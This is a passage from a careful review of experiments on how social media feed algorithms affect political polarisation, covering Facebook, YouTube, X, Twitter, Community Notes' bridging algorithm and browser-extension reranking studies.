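Another approach is to put a real person on a simulated platform. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, recruited 122 people to spend ten minutes on a platform similar to X. Each person was the only human among 30 LLM agents, which had already filled the platform with posts about universal basic income. In one version the agents were extreme and confrontational, and in the other they were moderate and admitted doubts. The feed was split evenly between posts for and against basic income, or 70–30 in either direction.

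On a five-point scale, people rated the polarisation of the debate at 4.46 in the extreme version and 3.35 in the moderate one. They also found the extreme version more emotional and saw less uncertainty in it. These ratings mostly confirm that the agents wrote as instructed.

Neither the tone nor the balance of the feed had a statistically significant effect on participants' own opinions. The largest shift, 0.41 points against basic income, occurred among people who saw extreme agents and a feed that was mostly opposed. Average shifts in the other five groups were 0.10 points or less. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also had no comparison group that stayed off the platform. The paper's figures on likes and comments imply about 137 participants, which differs from the number it reports, and it does not explain why.

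These results fit poorly with simulations in which opinions move a long way. Participants had only ten minutes, though half an hour was enough to have an effect in England. The participants in England were party supporters talking live, whereas most of Donkers and Ziegler's participants had moderate views on basic income and were reading old posts. The agents wrote nothing new during the session, so nobody answered the participants' comments.

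The tone did affect how much people wrote. They averaged 0.77 comments among the moderate agents and 0.28 among the extreme ones. Donkers and Ziegler warn that people with stronger opinions might react differently. If such people keep commenting on a real platform while moderate users fall silent in heated debates, the posts will make the public look more divided than it is, even if nobody has changed their mind.

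## Feeds with fewer like-minded or more opposing sources: Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and X

In one of the simulations, agents became more moderate when they heard from neighbours with opposing views. Researchers have tried similar changes on real users of Facebook, Twitter and X (Twitter's name since 2023), and on a copy of YouTube. Some reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources, and others added posts from opposing sources.

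*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics and Meta, Facebook's owner, ran together during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta employees were co-authors, but the lead academics controlled the analysis, took no money from the company and could publish whatever they found.

### How much of Facebook is like-minded?

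The team first measured how much of what Americans saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources. A Facebook program estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each Page or group received the average score of its audience. Sources scoring 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and those scoring 0.6 or above as conservative.

The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, 14.7% from opposing ones, and the rest from sources in the middle. About a fifth of users, or roughly 48 million of the platform's 231 million monthly users in the United States, got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Slightly more, 23.1%, got less than a quarter from such sources.

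These figures classify posts by who shared them, so a conservative friend's holiday photos count as like-minded content for a conservative user. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw. The figures also don't separate the algorithm's influence from people's choice of friends and Pages, so they are evidence of echo chambers but not necessarily of filter bubbles.

### Cutting like-minded posts by a third

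From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants. The researchers used the strongest setting that didn't leave some people with almost empty feeds. The final sample was 23,377 users who answered at least one survey after the election. The table shows where the posts in their feeds came from.

| Source of posts | Normal feed | Feed with fewer like-minded posts |
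|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Only about two-fifths of the posts that replaced like-minded content came from opposing sources. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning, so the treatment reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources more than it increased their exposure to opposing ones.

The two groups did not differ measurably on any of eight preregistered measures, which included affective polarisation, extremity of ideology and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. That is about half the difference between like-minded and mixed discussion in the English experiment, which was a little less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers also tested whether some groups responded differently, such as strong ideologues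 or people who saw a lot of political content. None of their 272 estimates was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The treatment looks smaller if one counts only political posts. Participants with normal feeds saw about 267 posts a day. If their feeds resembled the median user's, about 18 of those were political, and about 10 of the 18 came from like-minded sources. Cutting those 10 by a third would remove three or four posts a day. This rough calculation makes the lack of any effect less surprising.

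Participants in the treatment group also compensated a little for the change. They were more likely than people with normal feeds to comment on or share each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to react to each opposing post.

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran two other experiments in the same project. In one, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In the other, they removed reshared posts, which left people knowing less about politics, as Reason magazine reports. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, which helped to lead the project, concludes that all three experiments considerably changed what people saw but did not notably affect their political attitudes.

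### A copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the common criticism that YouTube's recommendations draw viewers towards political extremes. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations.

Their first three experiments used the same design. Participants watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were evenly split between the two sides. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered surveys about a week before and straight afterwards. The researchers recruited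 7,851 people and analysed 6,044, after excluding those who took part more than once or did not engage with the videos.

People who already leaned one way on the issue started with a video from their own side. Slanted recommendations increased the share of like-minded videos they chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. The increase would have been about 12 points if they had chosen at random, so the software's selection affected what people watched.

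Slanted recommendations hardly affected participants' views. In the third experiment, on the minimum wage, they made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative. The researchers found no significant effect on policy opinions in the other comparisons of slanted and balanced recommendations. They also found no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

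Like-minded discussion in England moved opinions by the equivalent of 0.05 to 0.07 points on this scale. Liu and colleagues calculate that their experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 points, so they would probably have detected a consistent effect as large as the English one. Talking to like-minded people for half an hour may change opinions more than watching like-minded videos for 23 minutes, but the studies also differed in their issues and survey questions.

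Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. Among moderates who got balanced recommendations, there was no clear difference. This is roughly what one would expect from a filter bubble, because the slanted recommendations turned a chance first video into a one-sided session. But the effect was small, and a significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the two groups responded differently.

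Liu and colleagues also tested the idea of a rabbit hole, in which recommendations become more extreme the longer someone watches. In the real recommendations they collected, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones, so for a fourth experiment they made their own sequences of videos about the minimum wage, some of which became steadily more extreme. The 1,032 participants could not choose what to watch. The increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect on opinions than sequences that stayed at the same level.

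The slanted recommendations were still milder than the worst possible filter bubble, since one video in four took the other side. Unlike YouTube's, they also didn't adapt to each person's viewing history. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that months or years of viewing could have effects that can't be seen in a single session, and that their samples could have missed a small group of highly susceptible people.

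### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer. About 85% of the main sample of 4,965 people said they had used their assigned feed most or all of the time.

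Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed on the same feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
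| Prioritising issues that matter most to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes after people switched the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none were after they switched it off. Overall, switching it on made people's answers to the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative.

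Affective polarisation did not change. The researchers combined it with party identification in a single measure, which moved by no more than 0.004 standard deviations in either case. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may change quickly, while deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

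The opinions moved in the same direction as the content. The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The algorithmic feed had more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% compared with 14.6%), more posts from political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3% compared with 26.7%).

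Some people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists they found there. If they had returned to the chronological feed at the end, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues argue that switching the algorithm off had so little effect because people already followed the accounts they had found through it.

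Another possible reason is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. For example, they were older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality, such as how much people like to control what they see.

X's algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats too, from 5.4% to 9.3%, so it did not simply create a filter bubble. Democrats' views hardly changed, and most of the shift came from Republicans and independents. The sample was too small to test this difference between groups reliably. If it is real, the algorithm increased issue polarisation by moving one side further from the other, even though it left affective polarisation unchanged.

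### Adding the other side

Besides reducing like-minded posts, researchers have tried to make feeds less one-sided by adding opposing sources. The results of two experiments that did this seem to conflict.

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017 they offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account (a bot) for a month. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants did not know in advance what it would post. They could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages.

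Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy opinions, a statistically significant change. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but chance could easily explain so small a change. Psychologists call moving away from a message's position a backfire effect.

Only 57% of the Republicans who received the offer agreed to follow the bot. Bail and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.19 points for those who followed it and 0.60 points for the 53 who answered every question about its messages correctly. To get 0.60, they attribute the whole effect to those 53 people, which makes sense only if the bot did not influence anyone who paid less attention. The 0.19 estimate is more plausible.

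Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found a more encouraging result on Facebook. In February and March 2018, 37,494 Americans completed a survey. At the end, each was randomly assigned to see an offer to subscribe to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, an offer to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, or no offer. They received no money for subscribing, but about half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet.

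About two months later, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties on the feeling thermometer was 0.58 points smaller among those who had been offered opposing outlets than among those who had been offered like-minded ones. Among people who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.96 points. Over the long term, the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.58 points a year. Levy found no effect on political opinions.

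Only 17,635 people, fewer than half, took the final survey. The two groups that received offers were equally likely to drop out, so the comparison between them is fairly reliable. People who had received no offer were more likely to take the survey, so it is harder to tell whether opposing outlets reduced hostility or like-minded ones increased it, though Levy's results suggest the former.

Levy also found direct evidence of a filter bubble. People who subscribed to opposing outlets saw substantially fewer posts from their new outlets than people who subscribed to like-minded outlets did. Facebook's algorithm therefore weakened the change the experiment was meant to produce. Even so, people who received subscription offers visited the outlets' websites more often, including those of outlets they disagreed with.

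### Can both results be right?

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bail and colleagues reported changes in opinions, while Levy found an improvement in feelings. A conservative who reads more liberal news may come to dislike liberals less without changing any view on taxes. But the results for opinions still differ, because Bail and colleagues found an effect among Republicans and Levy found none.

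The source of the messages may explain part of this difference. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*, note that the Facebook experiment used news outlets. Much of what the Twitter bots posted came from politicians and other prominent partisans, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. A senator's attack on the reader's party is probably more likely to provoke a reaction than a news report with a liberal slant. Bail and colleagues suggest that resentment of elites could have contributed.

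How much choice participants had may also matter. Levy's participants picked outlets they recognised and could stop following them. The Twitter participants agreed to follow an account without knowing what it would post, and had a financial reason to keep reading even if it annoyed them. Such people may spend more time thinking of counterarguments than people who chose to read the other side. Neither experiment varied the source, tone and degree of choice separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

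The comparison groups also differed. Bail and colleagues compared people who received the offer with people who did not, so the effect could come from seeing more political content of any kind. In Levy's main comparison, both groups received offers of political news.

Later experiments give little reason to expect that showing people opposing views will generally backfire. Nyhan and colleagues increased the share of posts from opposing sources by about a third for three months, and people's ideology did not become measurably more extreme. Bail and colleagues noted when they published their results that two recent studies had failed to reproduce earlier backfire effects, in which people who saw a factual correction believed the false claim more strongly. The Twitter result is a reasonable warning against pushing politicians' messages at people who disagree with them, but it is poor evidence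 that opposing views usually make people more extreme.

### The dispute over the null results

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from the experiments that found no effect on attitudes. The objections concern how long the experiments lasted, when they took place, who took part and what the platforms were doing at the time.

Most participants had already spent years on Facebook, so if a feed gradually shapes people's views, removing a third of its like-minded posts for three months may not reverse the effect. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their experiment can't measure effects that build up over years, and call for longer studies and for experiments with new users. They also looked for larger effects among younger people and people who had joined Facebook more recently, and found none. That is some evidence against the objection, though even the newer members had used Facebook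 before the experiment began.

The result from X strengthens the objection by showing that switching an algorithm off can have no effect even when switching it on does. This could well explain why chronological feeds had no effect on Facebook and Instagram, where people kept the accounts they had already followed. It explains the results of Nyhan and colleagues' experiment less well, because they also reduced the posts people saw from like-minded friends and Pages they had already chosen.

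Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, for ethical reasons. They acknowledge that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good. Liu and colleagues tested an increase, but only over 23 minutes, and found very little change.

Timing may also have mattered, though it can't be the whole explanation. In the last weeks of a presidential campaign, people hear about politics everywhere and many have already made up their minds, so seeing one more or one fewer partisan post may make little difference. But Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment more than a year before an election and still found no change in affective polarisation. Two later experiments, both during the 2024 campaign, reduced it slightly by ranking posts according to their tone or their appeal across parties.

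Another problem is that the researchers changed only individual users' feeds. A participant's friends still read and shared the same posts, and politicians and media companies had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a change to a whole platform to have larger effects, because users influence one another and people who write posts adapt to what the algorithm promotes. This is plausible, but no experiment has tested it. But Nyhan and colleagues note that social media is a small part of most people's information, so even a large change on Facebook may matter little next to television, friends and family.

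Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Facebook as a whole may therefore have polarised people to some extent, even if changes to the feed had no measurable effect. This doesn't show that like-minded content was the cause, because people who deactivate an account lose all its political news and arguments, not only the like-minded part.

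### Facebook's emergency measures

The most specific criticism of the 2020 experiments is that Meta changed Facebook's ordinary algorithmic feed while they were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment on chronological feeds used the ordinary feed as its comparison, but the paper on that experiment did not report the changes.

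Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during the emergency changes. They conclude that much of the algorithmic feed's apparent advantage may have been temporary.

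The two percentages are not directly comparable. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users whom Facebook had repeatedly reported for misinformation. The study periods also overlapped only partly. Bagchi and colleagues mention both problems, and add that a surge of election falsehoods might have led them to underestimate the effect of the changes.

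Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes what the public knows about the changes. He helped write a leaked memo for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the memo covers only 12 of the 63 changes. One reduced the reach of posts with words that suggested claims of voter fraud. Facebook withdrew it on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiments ended. Others reduced the reach of likely hate speech or of low-quality news publishers. According to Jackson, the academics stand by their process and results, and say they had always cautioned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested.

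The criticism is stronger for misinformation than for polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues measured how often Facebook users saw untrustworthy news, not changes in attitudes, and said only that the emergency changes might have affected other results. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, both groups used Facebook's algorithm, so the changes should have affected both. The comparison between them is still fair, but it was made on an unusually restrained version of Facebook. Reducing content from like-minded sources might have had a larger effect on a platform that promoted more inflammatory posts.

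Outsiders can't check how much larger, because Meta has not published the full list of changes or their dates. The same problem could affect experiments that researchers run without a platform's help. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their seven-week experiment without their knowledge.

### Why a sorted feed need not change attitudes

Half of what people saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources, yet seeing much less of it made no measurable difference. Both findings can be true because people can be highly segregated by opinion even if nobody influences anybody. If people form their political views through their families, work and neighbourhoods, and later befriend the same people on Facebook, their feeds will be full of like-minded sources. Removing some of those sources would not remove the views that led people to choose them. Nyhan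 and colleagues suggest that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views.

People can also recreate sorting after someone disrupts it, by blocking accounts that support the other party. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports experiments that randomly assigned users a new follower, an automated account that appeared to support their own party, the other party or neither. Blocking a stranger for supporting the other party helps build an echo chamber, but it comes from hostility the user already felt.

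Whether a source is like-minded is also a crude measure of whether its posts are polarising. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues reduced a like-minded friend's wedding photos as well as the same friend's insults about the other party. Uncivil posts were already rare, and their share of the feed fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. If hostile content polarises people more than like-minded company does, an algorithm could remove a large part of an echo chamber and still leave most of the harmful content in place.

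## Ranking posts by approval across divides: Community Notes and two browser-extension experiments

Most of the feed experiments so far sorted content by which side it came from. Bridging instead ranks content by whether both sides approve of it, or by whether its wording is likely to ease division.

The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, which began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, the public saw a note if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), contributors tended to approve notes from their own side and reject notes from opponents, so a note could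 appear with the support of one camp alone. On 28 February 2022 the company replaced this rule with an algorithm based on agreement between people who usually disagree.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm turns ratings into numbers (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and tries to predict each one:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

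*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains the terms. The overall mean reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and a rater's generosity reflects how lenient that rater is. Viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle. The product of the rater's and the note's positions raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms can't explain, and it is the main score that decides whether the note appears.

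The software infers people's viewpoints from their ratings alone, with no data on who is on the left or the right. It places people close together if they rate the same notes alike. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted an extended version of the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that the main line of disagreement was left–right politics.

The software chooses all these numbers by minimising its prediction errors plus a penalty for numbers far from zero. The penalty is five times as heavy on a note's helpfulness as on its viewpoint, so when either could explain why people liked a note, the software attributes much of their approval to viewpoint.

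Suppose two notes each receive 20 ratings, all helpful. Ten people on the left and ten on the right rated the first note, while 20 people on the right rated the second. Left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and right-wing raters 0.5, and the model predicts that any of them would rate an average note 0.3. A helpful rating counts as 1, so each one is 0.7 higher than predicted.

| | Support from both camps | Support from one camp |
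|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings | 10 left, 10 right | 20 right |
| Note's viewpoint | 0 | 0.65 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.48 | 0.26 |

A nonzero viewpoint can't explain the first note's popularity, because it would raise the prediction for one camp and lower it for the other. The whole surplus of 0.7 therefore counts as helpfulness, but the penalty then shrinks it. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with no surplus to every note, so the score is 20 × 0.7 ÷ (20 + 9), or 0.48.

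For the second note, a right-wing viewpoint explains the ratings well, because everyone who liked it is on the right. The best fit gives it a viewpoint of 0.65, which accounts for 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.32 of the surplus. Another 0.26 counts as helpfulness, and the remaining 0.12 goes unexplained. (This calculation keeps the raters' numbers fixed, whereas the real software estimates everything together.)

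Under the main scoring model's current rules, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5. The first note passes both tests and the second fails both. X applies further checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings.

The viewpoint term stops a note from scoring well on support that its politics can explain, but the formula does not reward agreement across camps as such. Suppose ten people on the right rate a note helpful and ten on the left rate it unhelpful. Its helpfulness is 0.14, the same as that of a mediocre note that half of each camp likes. If both camps rate in equal numbers, a partisan note fails simply because half its raters reject it.

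### Why so few notes appear

Because of the penalty, a note's score also depends on how many ratings it has. In the example, a note that everyone in both camps finds helpful needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40. This protects against publishing a note just because a handful of people liked it, but it leaves many good notes unpublished until they get more ratings.

Laprevotte reports that about 9% of notes reach the public, on average 26 hours after the post. Andreou and Sirivianos put the share at 10.85% in data from June 2026. Reposts on X have a half-life of only about six hours, as Bertani and colleagues point out, so most of a post's audience has usually seen it before the note appears.

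Laprevotte examined notes that had passed every main test except the helpfulness threshold. A third of them would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in that position received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day. Since July 2025, people have been able to submit notes through their own AI systems. That produces more notes, but humans still have to rate them.

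Notes that do appear seem to work as corrections. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that the notes cut resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. That reduction is useful, but it doesn't show whether readers' opinions or their feelings about the other side change.

### Did the raters change?

Bertani and colleagues looked for an effect on raters. They compared the eight months before the switch to bridging with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

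Contributors split less cleanly into two camps after the switch. A measure of how well their approvals and rejections fit two opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649. But contributors also rejected one another's notes more often, and the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Both changes also appeared among contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

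The rise in negative ratings may come from how X decides who can write notes. New contributors must first rate other people's notes and build a record of matching the eventual consensus. An "unhelpful" rating is easier to justify, because one obvious flaw is enough, while rating a note "helpful" properly requires checking its sources.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the result. For example, Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which may have given people with the same party politics something new to disagree about. Bertani and colleagues also suggest that notes became more helpful, but the evidence is weak. Independent judges scored 80 notes from each period and rated the later ones higher on average, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

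### X's trial on ordinary posts

In June 2025 X began to test the same idea on posts that nobody had flagged as misleading, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). When early likes suggested that a post might appeal to people with different perspectives, X asked a small group of Community Notes contributors to rate it and say, for example, whether it brought people together or was just funny. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm that finds posts popular across divides. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge, told Axios that the company's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues".

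Social Media Today reported that the ratings did not affect how many people saw a post, though X said they might one day help to "spotlight" posts liked by people who normally disagree. In July 2025 the company described the participants as a small, random group, according to The Express Tribune. X does not appear to have published results or extended the trial to everyone since then. The evidence on ordinary posts comes from researchers who changed people's feeds without the platforms' help.

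### Lowering and raising hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many hostile posts people saw and left agreeable ones alone. The journal *Science* published the study in 2025.

In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, the researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feeds and sent them to the researchers' server, which reordered the posts and returned them about three seconds later.

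An LLM checked every political post for eight features:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep away from the other side
- biased treatment of politically contested facts

A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

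In total, 1,256 people completed one of two experiments, each with its own control group. Both lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three to provide a baseline. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts so far down the feed that the treatment group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. This raised exposure by 23%.

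On the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points more warmly on the feeling thermometer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 points more coldly than theirs. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

Both margins of error are wide (0.15 to 4.06 points for the warming, 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling), so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because feelings moved in opposite directions when the researchers increased and reduced the same kind of post. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar figures, with a warming of 3.24 points and a cooling of 2.56.

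The two effects were surprisingly similar in size, given that removing posts changed exposure by 91% and adding them changed it by only 23%. If the effect were proportional to exposure, adding posts would have had about a quarter of the effect of removing them. Perhaps hostile posts from one's own side are especially potent, or perhaps the first few account for most of the effect. But the margins of error are so wide that the true effects could also differ a great deal.

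The experiment helps explain the null result from Facebook in 2020, where reducing like-minded posts hardly changed how much incivility people saw. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by their content, and feelings changed within a week. This suggests that what like-minded people post matters more than how much of the feed comes from them. However, the two experiments also differed in platform, year and participants, which may account for some of the difference in results.

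While people were scrolling, seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4, and seeing more increased both. These differences had gone when people looked back over the week in the final survey. The change in feelings towards the other party lasted until that survey, but nobody measured it later.

Reordering did not measurably affect how long people spent on X or how often they posted, reposted or liked. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The study included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. Two-thirds of the participants were Democrats.

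### Five ranking algorithms on three platforms

Stray and colleagues' Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a wider set of changes for longer. Its browser extension altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the five ranking algorithms, or rankers, won a competition between research teams, and the organisers chose the other two. The software randomly assigned 9,386 American users to one ranker or to the platforms' ordinary feeds.

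- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they scored well for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The scores came from Perspective, software that Google's Jigsaw unit developed to rate online comments.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also moved items down for insults, attacks on people's identity, moral outrage and similar features.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that broke political stereotypes, for example by showing a liberal source taking a conservative position. GPT-4o selected the replacements and filtered out outrage bait and strongly partisan posts.
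- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others on such issues that should appeal to both parties. GPT-4o-mini predicted how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a post needed at least 3 from both.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news organisations with a range of political leanings, matched to topics that interested the user. These made up as much as 15% of the feed.

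The experiment ran for up to six months, but the final survey took place in January 2025, when participants had been using the altered feeds for roughly three to four months. The two Perspective rankers began in early September, but the other three started in October because of technical delays.

### Small changes in feelings and in time online

The researchers had preregistered a plan to pool the five rankers and compare them with the ordinary feeds. Their measure of affective polarisation combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. This measure fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap alone narrowed by 1.5 points.

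Part of that narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so warmth towards opponents must have risen by less than 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues describe their result as similar to the 2.1 points in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, but that figure covers only feelings towards the other party. Compared like for like, ranking hostile posts lower on X for a week increased warmth towards opponents more than the average ranker did over months.

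Only two rankers had significant effects of their own. "Add News" reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced it by 0.042. The estimates for the other three also pointed towards less polarisation, but chance could explain them.

Uprank Bridging, which raised constructive posts, had a significant effect only in the version that also lowered toxic ones. But the two versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that raising constructive posts is useless on its own. It was too small to put the five rankers in order.

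Diverse Approval is the ranker that most resembles Community Notes and Polis, a tool that maps opinion groups, so its lack of a significant effect is a little disappointing. But Community Notes uses ratings from real people with different views, whereas Diverse Approval used an LLM's guesses about two imaginary average voters, which the team did not systematically check against human opinion. The ranker also started late and worked only on main feeds, not comments. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a platform ranked posts by actual approval from people on both sides.

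The pooled effect on time online varied by platform. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The researchers don't know why time on X rose. Diverse Approval was again the exception and reduced time on X.

Platforms would probably care more about the effect on users' experience, which got slightly worse. In surveys, users reported whether they had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. An index of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). News is often unpleasant, and both rankers added posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker had no significant effect on the index and reduced polarisation about as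 much as Add News did, so it looks like the most practical of the five.

The experiment found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or well-being. News knowledge didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds were ranked by Add News, which was designed to increase it. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The lack of effects on empathy and support for violence is a reason to be cautious about what a small change on the thermometer means in practice, though these attitudes may also be slower to change.

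### How far to trust the result

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. Only 3,739 answered the final survey, though the researchers had hoped for as many as 12,000. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between the rankers and the ordinary feeds is probably fair. But the results come from people who were willing to keep research software on their computers, and who may be unusually patient.

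The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing there. Participants could still see the same platforms' ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably made the measured effect smaller than it would have been if the rankers had covered everything people saw.

Pooling makes the estimate more precise but harder to interpret, because 0.027 is an average over five quite different feeds, and no platform would introduce all five at random. Stray and colleagues are encouraged that all five estimates point the same way. But all five rankers share one control group, so if its members became more polarised by chance, every ranker would appear to reduce polarisation. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments would be.

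The researchers also tested about ten main outcomes. If the rankers had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be roughly a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. Preregistration rules out choosing the outcome afterwards, and the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues found a change in the same direction, so the reduction in polarisation is probably real, though the evidence isn't overwhelming.

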